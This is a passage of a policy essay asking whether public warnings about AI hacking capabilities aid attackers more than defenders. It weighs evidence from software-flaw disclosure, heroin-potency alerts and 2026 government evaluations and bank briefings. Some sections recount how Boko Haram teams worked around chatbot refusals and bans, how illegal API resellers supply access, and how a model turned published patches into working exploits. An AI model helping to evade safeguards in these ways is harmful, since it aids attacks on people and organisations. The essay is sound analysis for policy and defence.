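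David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because about 40 companies had received the model, which probably put it within reach of thousands of employees. On this view, the number of people with access mattered more than the number who had read about the model. Lindner also inferred from the episode that China had probably got in already, but offered no evidence beyond how easily a casual group had done so.

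The company that announced Mythos had a commercial reason to make its model sound formidable. Sam Altman, who is not neutral because he runs the rival developer OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The Mythos episode is therefore better evidence about company publicity than about capability warnings.

Al-Qaeda intended to do harm but never got the means, while the Mythos group got the means but, as far as anyone has reported, had no harmful intent. A case would support the argument for silence only if someone had both the intent and the means, and got at least one of them because of a warning.

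### How armed groups learn about AI

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fortune (2025) that extremists, criminals and spies became fascinated by generative AI when everyone else did, with the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the same article, lawmakers had heard of workshops where Islamic State and al-Qaeda taught supporters to use AI. If Warner is right, the product itself attracted misusers, a year before the first government institute for testing AI opened.

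Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge gathered much more detailed evidence in northeast Nigeria through 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of the group's main factions had used AI to help design explosives, troubleshoot weapons, plan operations and review them afterwards. In the study, Juelich doesn't measure how much more effective this made them or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

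The former members said they had learned about AI from other people. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State began training one faction around 2023 and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. One former fighter said the trainers gathered the leaders in a room and showed them a chatbot on a big screen, eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports. Each faction then set up its own AI teams, which asked the models questions on behalf of commanders.

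No step in this path involves government reports. The models were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, roughly the ones any newspaper reader could have named. Most of the use dates from 2023 and 2024, when official testing had barely begun. The teams used several models side by side and could switch when one refused, so they had less need than a lone user to know in advance which was best.

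The interviews do support the objection's third premise, though. The former members said refusals and account bans were manageable because selected users were trained to handle them and could get outside help. Developers say their safeguards have improved a good deal since then. But organized groups with patience and coaching did get harmful help from closed models, so a defender of warnings can't assume that safeguards will always stop misusers who act on a warning.

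In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), national security expert Rebecca Hersman proposes a center where officials and companies could pool secret information and run classified tests of models, partly to avoid public disclosures that might inadvertently help adversaries. But Hersman, like Juelich, has found that terrorists mostly use AI for practical jobs such as surveillance and choosing targets. A warning about a model's skill in virology or browser attacks would be of little use to people who mainly want help with those jobs.

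### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Criminal hackers are more likely to read a technical assessment, and they were active in autumn 2026. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using software, built for authorized practice attacks, that lets an AI model carry out an intrusion step by step. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the spread of this software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the channel through which programs send requests to a model, and the resellers sell access to models without the developer's permission.

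The timing could make it look as if the July assessments prompted the misuse. The GLM-5.2 report, the Kimi K3 assessment and AISI's study of open-weight models all came out that month. Criminals might have read all three, spent August setting up, and begun in September.

However, the attacks would probably have come after the assessments even if no criminal had read them. Officials test a model because it is new and capable, and criminals adopt it for the same reasons. Between July and September, Moonshot released Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and the attack software circulated widely. Any of these could explain a rise in September, and the dates alone can't separate their effects from the effect of a government document.

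Even the date of the rise is uncertain. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On September 22 Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On November 3 experts still hadn't seen attackers exploit software flaws at a rate that matched the number being discovered, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise to September. The two November statements may be about different things, since an attacker can break in with a stolen password without exploiting a software flaw. Victims also tend to discover and report intrusions late. The starting date is too vague to match confidently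 to a publication date in July.

To find out whether criminals use assessments to choose models, investigators would need to know which models attackers ran and when they switched. They could then compare two open-weight models of similar ability and price, only one of which a government had assessed, to see whether attackers switched to the assessed one after publication. Messages on seized computers would also help if the suspects had discussed where they got their information. Al-Zawahiri's memo is valuable because it is this kind of record, and nobody has published an equivalent for AI.

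The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. They gained speed, persistence and low cost. People who choose a cheap model that is good enough have limited use for a ranking of the strongest ones, although AISI's price comparison might interest them. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and highly likely to increase their speed and scale. This counts against the second premise if the premise means that warnings give people new aims, but less so if it means only that people choose better tools for their old ones.

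The third premise is easier to satisfy because a criminal whose account is banned can buy access from someone whose account still works. Resold access is weaker than a private copy of an open-weight model, since the model's refusals still apply and the developer can ban the reseller too.

The NCSC's post named the most widely used attack software and five other tools. The FBI had also warned about the leading one, saying that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Security teams learned what to look for, while attackers learned little because so many of them already had the software. The risk of naming a tool therefore depends a good deal on who already knows about it.

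### What novices, criminals and states would learn

Misusers who know little beforehand generally have more to learn from a warning but are less able to act on it.

A novice may learn from a headline that AI can now break into a company's network, which could be a new idea to them. But to act on it, they need a target, a way to collect money or cause damage, and enough knowledge to notice when the model has gone wrong. Lindner thinks AI most helps people with some technical background who used to get stuck or take too long. If so, the most worrying reader is someone between a beginner and a professional, who knows enough to use a good model but hasn't been following which ones are good.

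Organized criminals keep up with the market for AI tools because their income depends on it. They can test models themselves and learn what works from accomplices, resellers and their own experience. A warning might save them a week of testing. They could act on it immediately, but many would only be replacing an adequate tool with a slightly better one.

A state's intelligence service can test any released model and has probably done so. It learns more from a warning about an unreleased model, and it is the kind of reader best able to steal that model or pay for a substitute. Even so, as the FBI's warning shows, state-sponsored hackers sometimes use the same widely available software as ordinary criminals.

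Some invented numbers show how these differences combine in the formula for added harm. The damage figures are in arbitrary units.

| | Novices | Criminal groups | State services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the warning | 10,000 | 500 | 40 |
| Share who learn something | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of those who change plans | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those who can use the model | 1% | 80% | 100% |
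| Readers who act on it successfully | 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Extra damage from each | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Added harm | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Novices learn the most in this example, but only one in 20,000 of them acts on what they learn. Criminals account for most of the successful use. Each adds little damage because most would have attacked anyway with another model, whereas a novice who succeeds wouldn't otherwise have attacked.

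The total depends most on the share of novices who can use the model. If that share rises from 1% to 10%, the harm from novices goes from 50 units to 500, far more than everything else in the table. The share probably grows as models need less human help. GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy came with its cyber safeguards off, so a novice with an ordinary account can't count on it. But if an open-weight model reaches the same level, a novice will need much less skill to act on a warning about it than al-Qaeda's recruits needed in 1999.

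## Evidence from software flaws and public health warnings

Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings about AI capabilities lead to more misuse, but researchers have studied two older kinds of public warning that raise the same worry. Security researchers have announced software flaws for decades, knowing that attackers read the announcements. Health officials warn drug users when unusually strong heroin is on sale, and some users may hear this as a recommendation. The warnings appear to have attracted some attackers to the flaws and some users to the heroin. It is much harder to tell whether they increased total harm, because they also prompted other people to protect themselves.

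### Attacks on newly announced flaws

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) chose 328 software flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one on 14 honeypots, computers that researchers connect to the internet as bait. Attacks on a honeypot are easy to pick out because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it. The counts covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. At any given time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch (the maker's fix), or published with one.

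The paper's simplest method was to calculate the change in attacks on published flaws minus the change in attacks on flaws that were still secret, so that a general rise in hacking would cancel out. By this method, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. However, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, and the paper's table mistakenly enters this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average increase from 0.74 to about 0.25. That is less than the standard error of 0.33 that the paper gives for its original estimate, so it could easily be due to chance.

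A second method compared each flaw with itself over time, and its estimated effect of publication was 0.11 more attacks per machine per day. A third also accounted for the time since publication, and its predictions vary widely. In one simulation, a published flaw still drew about 35 attacks a day a year later. In another, daily attacks rose only from about 5 to about 5.2. All three methods point to more attacks after publication, but their estimates of the increase differ, and their results conflict on whether a patch makes attacks on a known flaw more or less common.

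Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks during the study, so a few of them could strongly affect the results. The honeypots recorded attempted attacks but didn't measure damage. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that attacks could increase while damage stayed low if most users had already installed the patch.

Attackers also use zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has announced. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for these in records from 11 million Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share data with the antivirus company Symantec. They started with malicious files that Symantec had since learned to recognize and searched old download records for each file's first appearance. Between 2008 and 2011 they found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and one lasted 30 months.

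For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks before disclosure reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. This fits the argument for silence well, because a few attackers had kept each flaw to themselves until disclosure made it available to others.

The figure of 100,000, however, is the top of the range, and it counts different malicious files, some of which were probably repackaged copies of the same attack. The sample also contains only flaws for which somebody already had a working attack, and Bilge and Dumitras think most of the growth came from other criminals reusing those attacks. They also had no comparison group of exploited flaws that stayed secret, and attacks on some of those flaws might have spread anyway. The Conficker worm, for example, infected about 370,000 machines before anyone disclosed the flaw it exploited.

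Disclosure also hurts attackers who already know of a secret software flaw. Bilge and Dumitras report that buyers of new attacks sometimes pay in installments, and that each later payment depends on the flaw remaining unpatched.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on software flaws whose finders told the public immediately with attacks on flaws whose finders first told the software maker or security companies. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to Mitra and Ransbotham's summary for LSE Business Review. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of their potential targets, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same.

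Mitra and Ransbotham infer that firms protected themselves faster after a public announcement and that attackers moved on once their attacks stopped working. The timing makes this plausible, but the alerts don't directly record what defenders did. Immediate disclosure also had a bigger effect in periods with many newly reported flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security staff. If AI warnings work the same way, several at once could be riskier than the same number spread over a year.

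Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study can't show what would have happened if the finders had said nothing. It supports the narrower conclusion that counting attacks only in the first few weeks makes disclosure look worse than it is, because the attacks it prevents would have come later.

### The announcement and the attack code

A person who announces a flaw may or may not publish code that exploits it. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker's decision with a formula that helps to separate the two:

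Profit = ρ × k × n × (1 − θ) − C₀ − c × k

Here k is the number of attacks, n is the share of computers that have the flaw, θ is the share of those computers that are patched, and ρ is the value of each successful attack. Each attack costs c, and C₀ is the one-off cost of writing or acquiring the attack code.

Suppose someone can launch 1,000 attacks at 10 cents each. One computer in five has the flaw, half the owners of those computers have installed the patch, and each successful attack earns $10. The attacks would cost $100 and bring in $1,000. An attacker who would have to spend $5,000 writing the code will not act on an announcement of the flaw. If somebody then posts working code for free, the same attacker can make $900. More people know about the flaw after the announcement, but only those who can get the code for less than $900 have a reason to attack.

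A patch protects the users who install it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. In Arora and colleagues' data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published when there was no patch, and 16 days after when there was one. Attacks seem to have come faster when more technical information was available, although both averages come from a small number of flaws. The study also recorded whether attack code was public, but a single flaw determined its estimate of the code's effect, so the estimate can't show how much the code matters.

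Bilge and Dumitras measured the time to first attack for a set of software flaws, and 42% of those disclosed from 2008 to 2011 were attacked within 30 days. These delays are a poor guide to the present, because in Lee's 2026 test, described earlier, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, many criminals could afford C₀ without knowing how to write the code. An announcement that comes with a patch may therefore be nearly as useful to them as a working attack.

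A capability warning usually contains no attack code, but the model it describes is a tool for writing it. If the model is open-weight, the warning may work more like a notice of where to find such a tool for free than like a bare announcement. How much this lowers C₀ depends on how much help the model needs, and Kimi K3 still needed a good deal. With a closed model, C₀ also includes the effort of getting past the safeguards.

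### Alerts about strong heroin

The potency that makes strong heroin dangerous also attracts some users. Warnings about AI capabilities carry a similar risk, because the skill that worries defenders is the one misusers want. Drug alerts are therefore a good place to look for an advertising effect.

On May 5, 2011, the coroners' service in British Columbia, Canada, warned the public about stronger heroin. BC Gov News' *BC Coroners Service warns of rise in heroin-related deaths* reports that the service had seen more than 20 heroin-related overdose cases in four months, over twice as many as in the same period of 2010. Police had confirmed that heroin sold in some areas was "at least twice as potent as usual". The warning advised people never to take drugs alone and, where possible, to use services with access to medical care.

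Kerr and colleagues (2013), in *'It's more about the heroin'*, interviewed 18 people in Vancouver who injected heroin. Nearly all knew about the warning about strong heroin, and nearly all said they had done nothing to reduce their risk of overdose. Many said they had sought out the strong heroin. Dealers' sales tactics, poverty, withdrawal and the wish for a more intense effect all discouraged people from following the official advice. Druglink's *All the dope that's fit to print?* (2013) adds that the interviews took place two weeks after the warning, and that some users saw a chance to sell the stronger heroin themselves.

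Miller (2007) had found much the same in Australia in *Media reports of heroin overdose spates*, based on interviews with 60 people at two needle and syringe programs in Geelong in April and May 2000. None had changed how they injected or how much heroin they used after media reports of a cluster of overdoses, and none had told other users about a "killer batch". A "substantial minority" said they sought out stronger batches. Miller asks in the subtitle whether such reports are "risk advertisements", and concludes that they have little value for public health and may have the opposite of the intended effect.

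People who pass on drug alerts have also noticed the problem. In *We don't live in a harm reduction world*, a study of how to design alerts, a participant who had not used a drug in 20 years said the wording made the heroin look great and worried about sending such alerts to clients.

All of this is weak evidence that warnings cause harm. The two interview studies had a total of 78 participants and no comparison group, and they relied on participants' accounts of their own behavior. Heroin users talk about quality all the time, and dealers boast about it, so some of these people would have looked for strong heroin without an official warning. In Vancouver, conversations about heroin quality had blurred people's memories of what the warning said and when it came out. In Geelong, very few participants had experienced a cluster of overdoses, so many were talking about a largely hypothetical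 batch.

Neither study measured whether overdoses increased. Druglink describes an Australian study by Shane Darke and colleagues that compared 322 heroin samples with 61 overdose deaths in the same part of Sydney over two years. Purity and deaths were only moderately correlated, and a third of the cases also involved alcohol. Someone who finds a stronger batch is probably at greater risk, but the number of people who look for one is a poor measure of how many die.

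Larger surveys are more encouraging. *Informing Drug Alerts in Australia (IDAA) Survey* (Akhurst, Pierce and colleagues, 2024) questioned 567 people who used illegal drugs, and 77% had seen or heard an alert in the previous five years. Asked about the most recent one, 79% said they had not tried to obtain drugs that matched it. Among those who had ever used that type of drug, 18% said they had stopped using it, 20% had avoided the drugs in the alert, and another 18% had changed how they used it, most often by taking smaller doses.

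Survey respondents may give the answer they think researchers want. The survey also covers different people and drugs. Its respondents most often remembered alerts about MDMA, methamphetamine and cocaine, and about two-thirds used drugs no more than weekly. Someone who takes MDMA a few times a year can skip a suspicious pill more easily than a person in heroin withdrawal can skip a dose.

*Risk communication about high‐dose MDMA* (Keygan, Willoughby and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 625 people who had recently used MDMA. Some saw an alert and imagined having pills that matched it. The others saw no alert and imagined having pills that might contain twice the standard dose.

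| Stated intention | Saw an alert | Saw no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Would not take the drug | 45.4% | 20.7% |
| Would take less than usual at first | 46.7% | 69.0% |
| Would take the usual amount or more | 7.9% | 10.3% |

The alert clearly made people more cautious in what they said they would do. But Keygan and colleagues asked everyone to imagine that they already had the pills, so the experiment can't detect the effect that Miller and Kerr reported, that people went looking for the stronger product. The experiment also tested 18 versions of the alert, and giving the dose in milligrams rather than only calling it high made no significant difference.

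The surveys and the interviews could both be right, because an alert may put most readers off a drug while attracting a few. For a health agency, this can be a good result, since every reader who takes less of the drug is a success. A capability warning doesn't reduce misuse by discouraging ordinary readers, who weren't going to hack a company anyway. Its effect depends on the small group who want the dangerous product, and the heroin studies suggest that some of these people do treat a warning as a tip.

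The proportions still can't be applied to AI. Heroin users already want the drug, know where to buy it, and may be able to get it the same day, so the second and third premises of the argument for silence almost always hold for them. Most people who read that a model is good at hacking don't plan to hack anyone. Those who do are more like the heroin users, especially if the model is open-weight.

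### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to decide which lessons carry over from one field to another. They wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI initially declined to release in full in 2019 for fear of misuse. Both sides had borrowed arguments from the debate about software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was risky because the case for openness is unusually strong for software flaws.

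On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe consider what attackers would have discovered themselves or heard from each other anyway, and whether they can use what they read. Attackers have to notice and understand the information, and they may still need money, equipment or further knowledge to act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe place the people who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

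The range of people a publication helps depends on what it contains. An original scientific insight mainly helps skilled people who couldn't quite have reached it themselves, while ready-made attack code helps people with hardly any skill. As models need less human help, warnings about their capabilities become useful to less experienced people.

How much disclosure helps defenders also depends on whether they already had the information and whether they can use it. For defenders, the framework adds how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads. These factors favor defenders in software, because a maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

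Publicizing flaws works much less well for locks than for software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple remedy was to replace the master-key system, which owners would have had to do building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible. Publishing nuclear designs is worse still, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

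Shevlane and Dafoe think many uses of AI are more like the locks than the software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, people recognize each other by voice, and criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. A software update can't change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases.

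This conclusion applies less strongly to capability warnings. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, code and trained models, which attackers can use, whereas attackers mostly learn from a warning that a capability exists. They also focused mainly on fake text and fake voices, while many of the warnings issued in 2026 concern attacks on computer networks. Shevlane and Dafoe say that digital systems are generally the easiest to repair on a large scale. They also set aside all non-security benefits of publication, such as the ability to hold laboratories to account.

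Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should decide whether to publish by asking what they would want the whole field to do. They would leave out the common argument that a publication does little harm because the information is already available or someone else will soon publish it. This recommendation makes warnings harder to defend, because if every testing body excused its ranking by pointing to the others, the rankings could do a lot of harm together while each looked harmless.

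This is a good rule for AISI and CAISI when they consider each other's reports. It is less convincing for companies that advertise their own scores, because a government laboratory's restraint wouldn't stop Z.ai from publishing a comparison. Any estimate of what one more official report adds should take those advertisements into account.

### Warnings without a patch

A software flaw notice describes an error that somebody can correct. Some warnings about AI capabilities are similar, particularly those about flaws in a closed model's safeguards, which the developer can fix for every customer at once. Like the finder of a software flaw, officials have reason to tell the developer before the public, so that the problem can be fixed before misusers learn of it.

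A warning about what an open-weight model can do differs from a warning about a software flaw because there is no central fix, so defenders have to repair whatever the model might attack.

| | Software flaw | Weak safeguard on a closed model | Dangerous skill in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs to change | One piece of software | The developer's filters or training | Every system that the model could attack |
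| Who can make the change | The software maker | The developer | Many organizations, separately |
| How it reaches users | A software update | A change on the developer's servers | Slowly and unevenly |
| What misusers need besides the notice | Attack code | An account and a working bypass | Computing power and some skill |

Ordinary patches and better passwords still help defenders in the open-weight case. The NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 exploited no new kinds of weakness. But a warning that a model is good at hacking, unlike a notice about a flaw in one program, doesn't help a hospital decide which of its hundreds of programs to update first.

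In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, the faster start to attacks did not raise the total number, and they think this was because defenders also moved faster. Without a faster defense against AI misuse, attacks may start sooner and the total may rise. Suppose that attackers carry out ten attacks a week. If they begin in week 5 and stop after week 14, they make 100 attacks. If an earlier announcement makes them begin in week 1 but also leads defenders to stop them after week 10, they still make 100. If defenders do nothing new, the attacks last from week 1 through week 14 and the total is 140.

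The figure of 40 extra attacks depends on the assumption that criminals would otherwise have taken four more weeks to start using the model. For a widely advertised open-weight model, they might have needed only one more week. The warning would then add ten attacks, and defenders could offset them by finishing their repairs a week earlier.

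## What defenders and the public gain

Premise 4 of the argument for silence compares the harm a warning adds with the harm it prevents. The harm prevented depends on what readers do after a warning that they could not or would not have done before. A hospital's IT manager might learn of a new danger and prepare for it. Or the manager might have known for years that the old servers needed replacing, but get the money only after a government agency says the replacement is urgent.

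### AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, and announced the model on April 7, 2026. AISI published its results later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

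AISI also ran the model on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

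AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders. It advised organizations to install security updates regularly, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for basic protection.

None of this advice was new, but readers could learn which companies should worry most. Companies that had neglected basic security learned that a model could take over a network like theirs, which nobody had yet shown for networks with a good security team. Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting* reported both the finding and its limits, so at least some business readers saw both.

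The timing also suited defenders. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organizations, so misusers couldn't do much with the news, except for people like the forum group that got in without permission. Defenders could start on their updates the same day. In July, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete the same simulated attack, so defenders had about three months' notice.

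### Briefings for banks

Officials in Washington acted before AISI's results came out. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports. White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said it was meant to make the bankers aware of the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell believes the meeting resulted from Anthropic's talks with the government.

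This episode supports the case against publicizing dangerous capabilities. Officials privately reached some of the country's most important defenders, and within days Wall Street banks were testing Mythos themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Members of the public who read AISI's evaluation could not test the model.

In Britain, a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank of England met on April 22, two weeks after the announcement, to discuss the model. The group declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg Government's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026), though this was the industry's assessment of itself. The next day, *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the Bank and the trade body UK Finance had warned banks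 and insurers to strengthen their defenses, which suggests the sector still had work to do.

The British authorities then went public with a joint statement, issued on May 15 by the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarizes it. In the version the FCA published, the authorities ask firms to consider automated defenses that work as fast as AI-driven attacks, and to make sure they can recover quickly. They presumably published the statement because they regulate many more firms than they could invite to a meeting. Private briefings suit defenders who are few, well known and already in touch with a regulator, which small manufacturers and dental practices are not.

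### The Five Eyes statement and the NCSC's instructions

On June 22, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement telling business leaders how to prepare for AI-driven attacks. It advised them to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse for a breach. The agencies conceded that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". They named no model and gave no test results. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement light on details and said it mostly restated core advice.

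The British warning of December 1 was far more specific. It consisted of AISI's report that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and an NCSC blog post on what to do about it, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range. The models started without any login details and had to win administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest of the model's 12 successful runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

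*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. Automated protection was running, but no security staff were watching or responding. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the fullest account of the NCSC's post. The NCSC warned readers not to take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet recognized standards. It then gave technical teams three priorities:

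- Start with whatever is connected to the internet. Disconnect anything that doesn't need to be, and install updates on the rest within hours rather than days.
- Plan to replace or remove old internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, update or monitor, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.
- Strengthen everything else with passkeys or multi-factor authentication, tested backups and practice at responding to incidents.

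The NCSC also said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It expected open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on AISI's work on how far they lag behind closed models. That gives a board something close to a deadline, which neither AISI in April nor the Five Eyes agencies in June had offered.

### Warnings without a usable instruction

A critic could say that none of this helps defenders. Security agencies have recommended prompt updates and backups for decades. If a warning adds only the news that a model is good at hacking, it informs attackers without giving defenders any new advice.

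The Five Eyes statement is the easiest to criticize this way, but it gave attackers almost nothing to use, since it mentions no models they could choose from. The criticism is more serious for AISI's reports, which identify models and give their results. Such reports need to help defenders enough to make up for what misusers learn from them.

Part of the answer is that the December instructions were easier to use than the earlier ones. A hospital that can't tell from a test score which programs to update first can start with those that can be reached from the internet. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* breaks the job down further. Its first step, which even a small organization can take, is to list the organization's systems and identify which of them outsiders can reach.

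Defenders may also lack permission more than knowledge. In the September article on AI and attackers, Martin describes how Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains why AI helps attackers more than defenders. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems", and argues that attackers get a clear signal when something works, whereas defenders experiment on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad update can take down a company's network just as an attack would, so a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

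If Flake is right, a warning can help defenders without teaching them anything technical. Suppose a security manager wants to take the payment system offline on a Friday afternoon for an urgent update, and the sales director wants to wait until Monday. The manager has a better chance of winning the argument if the national cybersecurity agency has just said that organizations should install such updates within hours.

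This doesn't help an organization that has no security staff, or one that depends on an old machine it can't afford to replace. The criticism is largely correct for these organizations. The NCSC's instructions might also have worked just as well without AISI's results. The Five Eyes agencies tried something like that in June, but nobody seems to have measured how many organizations followed their advice, so there is nothing to compare with December.

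### Whether organizations changed anything

The best evidence would be a survey of how quickly organizations fix serious flaws, carried out before the warnings and repeated afterwards. Alger (2026), in *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours*, reports the first half, a survey of more than 900 security practitioners. Only 9% said they fixed serious flaws in live systems within 24 hours, while 74% took between one and seven days. The results came out in June, but the survey took place in January, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report security incidents*, so it describes the situation before Mythos. Nobody appears to have repeated it since.

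Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 firms each install a security update after five days, and criminals need two days to build an attack from it. Each firm is then exposed for three days, for a total of 3,000 firm-days. If a warning persuades 50 firms to install the update within hours, the total falls to 2,850. But if the same warning also leads criminals to a model that cuts their work to one day, the other 950 firms are exposed for four days each, and the total rises to 3,800. To bring it back to 3,000, the warning would have to persuade 250 firms to update within hours.

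Changes in behavior are hard to trace to a warning. Martin wrote in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes statement. But software makers had also begun using models such as Mythos to search their own products for flaws, and finding more flaws leads to more patches whatever the agencies say. The patches also protect only the customers who install them.

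*Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) collected accounts from security consultants. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture said that clients at first put about 80% of their effort into patching faster, and now put about 80% into rethinking their whole approach. Kathryn Hall of Optiv said that "boardrooms are now listening", but that progress varied a lot between organizations. This is what Flake's maxim would predict. However, the consultants sell the services that worried boards buy, and they offered impressions, not measurements. They also dated the change to Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos in April, so Anthropic may deserve more credit than any government.

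Later statements suggest that there was still much to do. On August 27 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories said there was still a "limited window" to strengthen defenses, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. In November, the NCSC complained in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed. That complaint could be fair even if they had improved a good deal since April. But there is no solid evidence that official warnings either made organizations patch faster or attracted criminals.

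### Checking developers' claims

Defenders and the public also gain a way to check what developers say about their own models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public had little information to judge it by. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an article by the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie in Schneier on Security, compared the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic had said that the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its predecessor, but not how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Schneier and Lie pointed out that if a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

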